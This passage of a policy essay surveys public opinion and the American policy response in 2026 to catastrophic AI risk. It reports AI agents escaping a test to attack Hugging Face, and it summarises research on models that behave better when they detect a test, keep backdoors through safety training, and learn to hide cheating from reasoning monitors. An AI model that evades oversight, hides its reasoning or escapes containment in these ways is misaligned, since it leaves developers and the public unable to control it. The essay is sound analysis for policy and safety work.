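Nobody knows yet how the response to advanced AI will turn out, so the scores cannot be fitted to a known outcome. The main difficulty is that "AI risk" covers many different harms. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of human extinction, a lost job or a higher electricity bill. The table therefore scores catastrophic AI risk separately from AI's other harms, using the same tests as the thirteen earlier cases.

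| Feature | Catastrophic AI risk | AI's other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Yes | No |
| Visible victims | No | Yes |
| Consensus | No | For some |
| Available fix | No | For some |
| Industry opposition | Yes | Yes |
| Activists | Yes | Yes |

The other harms' scores vary widely. People agree that data centres use a lot of electricity, for example, but economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy. A government can make data centres pay for their own power, but it has no tested way to protect a whole occupation.

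### Dread

At least five polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI's worst outcomes, but they worded their questions very differently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* report how concerned people were, while Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many thought extinction likely. A Politico poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), offered several levels of risk. YouGov asked about technology in general.

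| Poll | People asked in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Adults, September | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Fox News | 1,004 registered voters, February to March | AI eventually takes control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
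| YouGov | Adults, March | A technology ends the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May to June | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |

Much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and could say the same about asteroids. Jain's question, which is about what people expect to happen, gets the lowest figure.

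How a poll recruits its respondents also affects its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns against polls of people who sign themselves up online. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Quinnipiac phones random numbers and Fox draws names from a voter file, so their figures deserve more trust than those from Politico's online poll, in which 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

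Other autumn polls show wide unease but are less useful for measuring fear of catastrophe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents could have taken that harm to mean mass unemployment as easily as mass death. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but about as many wanted it to protect workers.

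Polls that separate misuse from AI acting on its own find that more people worry about misuse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS and YouGov polled 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about what people would do with the models (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

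Fear of extinction had hardly affected how people ranked political issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. Another 25% thought AI would probably end humanity but did not name it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The November exit polls suggest more interest. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But that question mentioned the subject instead of letting voters raise it, and it combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for different reasons.

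Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in 2023, although the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 64% in 2024 to 71%. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September concern was rising quickly, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Reuters/Ipsos polls reported by The Straits Times, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference that could be chance. The share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

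National averages can also hide changes within particular groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The issue is not yet a liberal cause, though, since Republicans in the Fox poll were more worried than the average voter about AI taking control.

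Psychologists have done little of the detailed rating of AI that showed how much people dread nuclear power. Brauner and colleagues (2025) came close in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, when they asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 possible effects of AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived benefit influenced the overall value people gave an effect more than perceived risk did. This may limit how much people dread AI, because Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people dreaded hazards less if they enjoyed them. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults also found that people see both risks and benefits in AI. Catastrophic AI risk still gets a "yes" for dread, since an uncontrollable event that kills billions fits the definition and many people say they fear one, but the "yes" is weaker than for terrorism after 2001.

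### Visible victims

AI already has named victims, but none of them were harmed in a catastrophe. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Garcia and Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee about their sons that September, and the next month Character.AI announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was also facing lawsuits and regulators, so the testimony may not have been decisive.

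Workers and people living near data centres are easy to find too. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. He still has his job but can describe how he would lose it. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that the most common reasons included water use and electricity costs, which residents can document with a bill.

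Nobody can show the public a victim of human extinction. The July attack damaged a company, and the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September over the danger of extinction is a witness rather than a victim. Films partly make up for this by giving people something to picture. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said that people relate to it. Sunstein thought few Americans could picture a victim of climate change, whereas many can picture a robot uprising. But that picture could mislead, because people guarding against armed robots would pay little attention to software agents or engineered viruses.

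### Scientific consensus

Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk much more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of warming. AI experts come closest to agreeing that the danger is possible. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report took loss of control seriously but said that expert opinion on its likelihood varied widely, and that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. It came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents could break out of a test without their developer noticing at first. The attack did not show that they could resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

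Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

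With eight billion people alive, even the lowest of these figures, a 0.38% chance of extinction, equals about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance equals 240 million. Either would justify a great deal of safety research, which is cheap. The difference matters more for a drastic remedy such as halting AI development, because that could also delay new medicines and other benefits.

Disagreement about the cause is partly disagreement about what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore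 come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, though a researcher can have good reasons for doubt without knowing the term.

On remedies, about 70% of the researchers in the 2023 survey wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. They disagreed about what is now the central political question, whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a serious case for doubt about catastrophic AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that doing well on a test does not give a system power in the world. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to find and fix problems. An organisation can also control a system without perfecting its goals, by limiting its access and checking what it does, as banks do with staff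 they cannot fully trust. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than confine AI to a few companies, because a mistake by one of those companies could affect everyone. They also think nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction, since there are no past cases to count.

The objection to the percentages is good, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the chance is tiny. Slow adoption is less reassuring after July, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, which didn't require any customer to adopt them. A sceptic can reply that better isolation would have stopped them, and that security engineers have long known how to isolate a system. The dispute is over whether such controls will still work as AI systems become more capable.

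### Available fixes

Developers and outside testers can measure some dangerous abilities before release, for example by asking a model to find security flaws or giving it a chance to cheat on a task. These tests are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a model passes 10,000 tests without one dangerous act, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would commit about 300 dangerous acts daily. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

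Alignment training clearly changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deceiving people. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it broke the rules less when it recognised a test, so the true improvement may be smaller.

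Training can also miss behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that standard training might fail to remove hidden behaviour, but not that models acquire it by themselves, since the researchers planted it deliberately.

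Monitoring can catch some of what training misses. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) found that this caught much more cheating on programming tasks than looking at the model's actions alone. But a model that was also penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers can therefore use the written reasoning as a warning only if they don't train the warning signs away.

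A safety case organizes such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and aircraft already need similar arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several that an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this becomes harder to argue as models improve. Developers can then argue that their controls would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm, or that the model is trustworthy. Both arguments depend on the same imperfect tests, training and monitoring.

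Even with all these methods combined, no one can yet be confident that a system more capable than its overseers would behave well when it had a real chance to escape their control. Misuse has better remedies. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for parts of dangerous viruses, and AI developers can block many requests for help with weapons. These measures are incomplete, but a government could require them now at a modest cost.

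Stopping development is the remedy most like a ban on CFCs. It would work for as long as everyone complied, but nobody knows how much it would cost or what research would make it safe to start again. Catastrophic AI risk therefore scores "no" on having an available fix, though misuse alone might score "yes".

### Industry opposition

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to The Blaze, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace development. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Amodei fears a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Employees of AI companies also asked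 for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Companies rarely ask for limits on their most profitable product, but they may have self-interested reasons to do so. Like DuPont in 1986, a company that expects regulation may prefer rules that also bind its competitors. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to rivals, while a shared limit would leave each company's position much the same. Kommersant adds that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like collusion under American competition law, which gives them a reason to want governments involved. Whatever the companies' motives, 74% of respondents in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

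Political spending shows how divided the industry is. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 by its own count. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) names the group's main donors as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave $25 million with his wife. Brockman was funding opponents of strict regulation while OpenAI's chief executive was endorsing a slower pace. In September Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

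Public First, a group that supports stricter rules, has received money from Anthropic and Amodei. (The London research firm of the same name that ran the Politico poll is a different organisation.) NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

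Those success rates are not very informative, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI committees had supported the losing side in nine of them. Across the twelve races, the committees spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. These figures combine two industries, and crypto companies spent much more than AI companies.

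Opponents of regulation won the one direct contest. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In November, Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, despite more than $4.1 million in support from Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow". But The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran, and that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Graham's defeat is therefore weak evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry.

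Catastrophic AI risk gets a "yes" for industry opposition because rich, organised companies are resisting strict rules. The opposition is much less united than the fossil fuel industry was in the 1990s, when no large oil company was paying for campaigns to limit its own product.

### Activist constituencies

Several groups are pressing for action on AI, but only some are mainly concerned about catastrophe. Bereaved parents want companies to protect children and pay for the harm they cause. Neighbours of data centres want lower bills or no data centre. AI company employees who fear extinction want slower AI development and the freedom to warn the public without losing their careers. These employees already have the kind of expertise that AIDS activists had to spend years acquiring before researchers would listen to them. They may lose some influence when they resign, because they can no longer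 see what their company is doing.

Campaign groups differ in how much they ask for. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. PauseAI organises protests for an international halt. Public Citizen (2026), an older consumer group, defends states' right to pass their own AI laws and emphasises children's safety.

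Each group can point to a poll that supports its position. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. But *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that likely voters preferred required safeguards when the other options were no regulation and a ban. People may support a pause when a pollster asks about it and still prefer a milder policy when given the choice.

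Catastrophic AI risk scores "yes" for activists because the groups campaigning on it are organised and, unlike the small society that campaigns on asteroids, can spend tens of millions of dollars on an election. Much of the money comes from people who made their fortunes in AI, so it could disappear if Anthropic's business suffered or its leaders changed their minds. Some campaigners depend less on Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stronger safeguards, spent more than $1 million in 2026 on campaigns against two candidates for Congress, both of whom lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). It plans to keep opposing candidates whom the AI industry supports, and Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

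## Where the AI concern of 2026 has been directed

The alarm over AI in 2026 grew largely out of safety tests that went wrong. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. Companies disclosed more incidents in September, including some involving government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

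People sometimes use the term "warning shot" for an event like this, which is harmful or alarming but not catastrophic, and could change minds about the larger danger. These events drew attention. In September an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of extinction went viral, and Amodei published his call to slow down. President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" that month, but on the 29th he signed a safety accord with the heads of AI companies.

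The table sorts the American response by what it was aimed at, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Target | Enacted or adopted | Proposed or unfinished | Could it help prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | About 40 local limits | Senate bill on permits and electricity costs, Texas moratorium | Only by slowing AI |
| Jobs | State rules on automated decisions | Retraining fund, federal commission | No |
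| Children | State chatbot laws | Federal online safety bills | No |
| Chip exports | Rule on renting chips remotely | Three bills due to join the defence bill | Partly |
| Cybersecurity | Order seeking early access to models | Liability for hacking by agents, security standards | Partly |
| Frontier-model safety | Three state disclosure laws, voluntary accord | FRONTIER Act, shutdown powers, ban on superintelligence | Yes |
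| Technical research | Existing company, charity and government budgets | $100 million a year for a federal testing centre | Yes |

### Data centres

Voters acted most directly on data centres. On 3 November they decided 41 local measures in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* listed 45 measures. Ohio had 20 of the measures, and the cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres with more than three-quarters of the vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimates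 that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Most of the larger restrictions have been promised but not enacted. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, has promised a moratorium on building data centres. On 9 November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and tell energy regulators to protect other customers from data centres' costs. The bill still needs a final vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

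In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres important to their choice, but *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that only 23% said "crucial", while 33% said "major", and that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

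Few of the people who oppose data centres seem to be thinking about catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its authors' August survey of 1,000 adults. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A town that votes to limit data centres to protect its water supply is directing its effort sensibly, but it would be a mistake to count that vote as effort against catastrophic AI risk.

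Data-centre limits could still reduce that risk by accident, since companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The most common limit in the Midwest is a cap of about 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the giant ones that AI companies want. National Law Review predicts that new capacity will become harder and slower to build. If Texas and Ohio adopted statewide limits, companies would lose two of their favourite locations.

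However, demand for data centres remains as strong as ever, according to National Law Review. Some of the limits on building them last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Developers can also build in a neighbouring county or another country. President Trump evidently thinks some American companies might build data centres abroad, since he has threatened to penalise those that do.

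The size of the effect depends on how many blocked projects move elsewhere. For illustration, if AI companies' computing capacity doubled every year and limits permanently removed 10% of it, capacity would reach any given level about eight weeks late. If three-quarters of the blocked projects went elsewhere, the delay would be about two weeks. The delay to frontier models may be even shorter, because a company short of capacity could cut back on free chatbots before training. A delay makes people safer only if someone uses the time to improve safety.

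### Jobs and children

Almost all measures to protect jobs from AI are still proposals. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has suggested a national fund to retrain workers and help employers keep them, and he and the Republican senator Mike Rounds want a commission to study how the economy will change. The closest laws cover how companies use AI to make decisions about people. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required checks for discrimination in hiring and housing, but has since repealed and replaced it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). New rules on automated decisions that take effect in Colorado and California in January 2027 may make hiring fairer, but they do not protect anyone from losing a job to AI.

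Efforts to protect children from AI have fared better, partly because the victims are identifiable and bereaved parents speak for them. In 2025 California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An outlook in National Law Review (2026) lists children's online safety and chip exports among the subjects with the best chance of a bipartisan law in Congress.

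None of these measures would stop a model from escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. They could help slightly if they led governments to hire people who know how to test AI models, since those people could later test for other dangers.

### Chip exports

Congress has made the most progress on chips, and the latest push came from a scandal at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rather than from an AI accident. Some members had wanted for years to stop China from getting the best American chips. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a measure for this purpose from the annual defence bill. That December the government agreed to let the company sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers.

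In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Huang says he never believed the former executive was a spy (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

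By 3 December, congressional leaders and committee chairs had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill. One would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills had been in preparation for months and had changed little, so this was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described. None is law yet. On the morning of 3 December, a supporter of the measures had put the chance of at least a couple passing at no more than 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The chance now looks better because the measures are due to be part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed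 every year for half a century.

Under a related rule, companies have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the same rule removes an export control on the weights of the most powerful models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The government had already said it would not enforce the earlier rule containing this control, so the immediate effect may be small, but the change still removes a protection against the spread of dangerous models.

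Chip controls could make a catastrophe less likely by keeping the most capable models away from some of the people who would misuse them. If countries ever agreed to limit AI development, inspectors could also use location tracking to check that nobody was cheating. But controls on China would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an American company was running the agents. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market where it can improve its chips. If he is right, the controls will matter less each year.

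### Cybersecurity

The government took its main step on cybersecurity before the summer's incidents. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give officials a month of access to advanced models before release to check for cyber dangers. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

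Several bills respond more closely to what happened in July. Two would let victims sue when an AI agent hacks them, and a third would direct the federal standards institute, NIST, to write security standards for organisations that use agents. Congress has not passed any of them. WilmerHale reports that recent staff and budget cuts have weakened the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity, so some effort in this area has decreased.

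Better computer security is one of the few measures that would help against both misuse and runaway models. A hospital or power company that fixes its security flaws is harder to attack, whether a criminal directs the AI agents or they act on their own. Better security does much less against other dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

### Laws on frontier models

The strictest American laws on frontier models are state laws, and they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws address the right danger, and incident reports could help regulators learn from near misses. But a developer can satisfy these laws with a weak plan, as long as it publishes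 the plan and follows it.

Other states have found it harder. A Utah bill with similar requirements failed in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Florida is trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

Congress has produced many proposals but no law. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Talks on a joint bill between the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled by the end of that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

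The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A company with 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need almost four months to do that many.

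The bill came out two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it grew out of a draft its sponsors had published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, asked in August for new language on keeping models contained.

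The main dispute is about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. The outline would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill, which he co-wrote over the summer, before Democrats take control on 3 January. The dispute resembles the stalemate over state law that delayed the American oil-spill act for fourteen years.

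The AI Kill Switch Act responds to the Hugging Face attack but might not have applied to it. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced this bill on 23 July. Developers would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is better suited to such a case because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

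Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their proposal directly addresses loss of control, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate and probably enough support to override a veto.

Some members of Congress have taken smaller steps that do not need a law. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress how to respond. Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies do not have to comply, but the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

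### The accord, the pause and outside evaluators

The White House accord has more precise commitments than most of these bills, but no legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

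CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the six companies set on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce by then how it will make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

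Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the companies' promise about unexpected access directly addresses what went wrong in the summer. Enforcement is weak because the companies hire their own auditors and the government cannot fine a company for missing a deadline. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too early to know whether the companies would keep their promises.

OpenAI took a more drastic step in September when it paused training of its most capable models, saying it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards. While it lasts, the pause removes the danger from that training, which no disclosure law does. But OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and its pause does not bind its competitors.

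Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could matter a good deal, because the summer's incidents happened inside companies during testing, and an evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release would arrive too late. The effect depends on how much access the evaluators get and whether they can publish their findings without permission.

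### Money and people

Good figures for safety work are scarce. The most useful count comes from Stephen McAleese, who estimated on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 100. Grants were fairly small too. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

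There seems to be no comparable count from after the summer of 2026, so it is unclear whether either field grew in response. An increase alone would not show a response, because both fields were already growing quickly. At the rates McAleese found, about 750 people would have been doing technical work and about 850 non-technical work by September 2026, even if no agent had ever left its test. The accord should add some staff at the six companies, but it gives no number.

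The clearest proposal for new public money is in Obernolte's bill, which according to Vedomosti would give the federal centre for AI standards and testing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year including computing, that would pay for 200 people, a third as many as McAleese counted in technical research worldwide. A year's funding would be less than the $117 million or more that Public First and Leading the Future spent on the 2026 elections. The centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice, and WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether it can still do its job after recent changes in its leadership and staff.

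Research effort also takes longer to appear than any other kind in the table. A town can ban data centres in one evening, but a laboratory needs months to win a grant and hire people, and new researchers may need years of training. Even a large surge in research that began in July would hardly show by December.

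## Whether AI will follow the successes or the failures

As of early December 2026, most of the response to the summer's AI incidents had been planned but not carried out. It could still turn out like the response to ozone depletion, like the swine flu programme, or like neither. Some people who work on AI policy think public alarm will make strong safety measures possible, while others expect it to misdirect effort. A third group thinks no past hazard is similar enough to AI to be much of a guide.

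### Alarm as an opportunity

In 2023 Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, introduced the idea of a "risk awareness moment", after which the people who decide on a measure are so worried about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be this worried, while a national law requires officials and perhaps voters to be. A warning shot or a book could bring about such a moment.

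The newsletter Attack Surface AI uses the term "clean warning shot" for an event in which AI is unambiguously the centre of the story. The July attack on Hugging Face seemed to fit. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked the day after OpenAI's disclosure whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* found the news from Washington surprisingly good, but thought it might be too soon to credit the attack.

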